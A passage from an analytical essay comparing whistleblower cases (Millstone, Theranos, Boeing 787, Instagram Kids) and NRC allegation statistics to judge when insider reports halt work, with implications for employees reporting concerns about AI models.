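| Boeing 787 | Badly joined fuselage sections | FAA | Could halt production or refuse deliveries | No stoppage known | None known |
| Instagram Kids | Research on harm to teenagers | The press | None | 13 days | More than five years so far |

One plausible explanation is that reports stop work when the recipient controls a licence. Millstone and Theranos fit this explanation. The NRC could hardly have kept two working reactors idle for more than two years without the power to withhold permission. Shultz's complaint to New York also fits, because New York did not control the federal certificate.

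The FAA had ample power over the 787 but did not use it to stop work, and work on Instagram Kids stopped even though no licence was involved. Even at Millstone, the NRC approved the disputed amendment after receiving the petition, and its project manager had known about the problem for two years before that. A regulator that can stop work still has to recognise the problem, and staff who have tolerated a practice for years may be slow to call it dangerous.

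Publicity alone does not explain the results either. National newspapers or magazines covered all four stories, and a televised Senate hearing also covered Salehpour's, yet 787 production continued.

The disruption caused by stopping work may matter as much as the power of whoever receives the report. Unit 1 was already shut down for refuelling when the NRC imposed its condition, and Instagram Kids had not launched. Halting 787 production would have disrupted a large factory, its suppliers and airlines waiting for aircraft. It also helped that CMS and the NRC could confirm serious faults by inspecting the sites, whereas the FAA had to judge a disputed forecast about how metal and carbon fibre would age.

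Four cases are far too few to distinguish between these explanations. If cost matters, though, a report about an AI model would be more likely to delay a training run that had not begun than to interrupt one halfway through. An employee's report would then have the best chance of working before the company had committed its chips and announced a date, but the evidence of danger is usually weakest at that stage.

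### Reports that led to less

All four insiders became famous, so a fairer estimate of what reports achieve has to include reports that led to nothing. The NRC publishes unusually good figures because it counts every allegation it receives about the plants, materials and suppliers it regulates.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, the agency received 261 allegations in 2024, each typically containing one to three concerns. Over the previous five years, it substantiated about 22% of concerns involving reactors and 47% of those involving nuclear materials. These figures include cases in which companies reported suspected wrongdoing by their own staff, so they don't measure whistleblowing alone.

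A substantiated allegation rarely leads to a reactor shutdown. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists roughly 130 between January 2022 and June 2026, or about 29 a year nationwide. The agency's response can be as mild as a citation or an order to correct a fault.

The Saint Lucie plant in Florida appears to have had no long shutdown after the NRC confirmed that staff in its operations department felt discouraged from raising safety concerns, the same kind of problem that had helped keep Millstone shut. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 35 allegations about Saint Lucie over the same four and a half years, 21 of them in 2024. Millstone drew nine in that period, and none is on the list of those substantiated with a response.

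The NRC received at least 1,000 allegations between 2020 and 2024, and none appears to have led to a shutdown on the scale of Millstone's. The true rate of such shutdowns is probably below 0.3% per allegation, because at that rate the probability of seeing none would have been only about 5%, assuming the allegations were independent. Shorter delays may be more common, but the NRC's figures do not include them.

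The figures also give workers little reason to expect quick help against retaliation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints that an employer had punished someone for raising a concern, which it calls discrimination complaints. Most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take up to a year. In 83% of the complaints that had passed an initial check and were already closed, the person withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion.

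The rates for AI could be higher or lower. A valid concern about an AI model would probably be harder to confirm than one about a reactor. But American reactors are a mature technology with few new designs, while AI companies release new models every few months, so their employees may have more serious problems to find.
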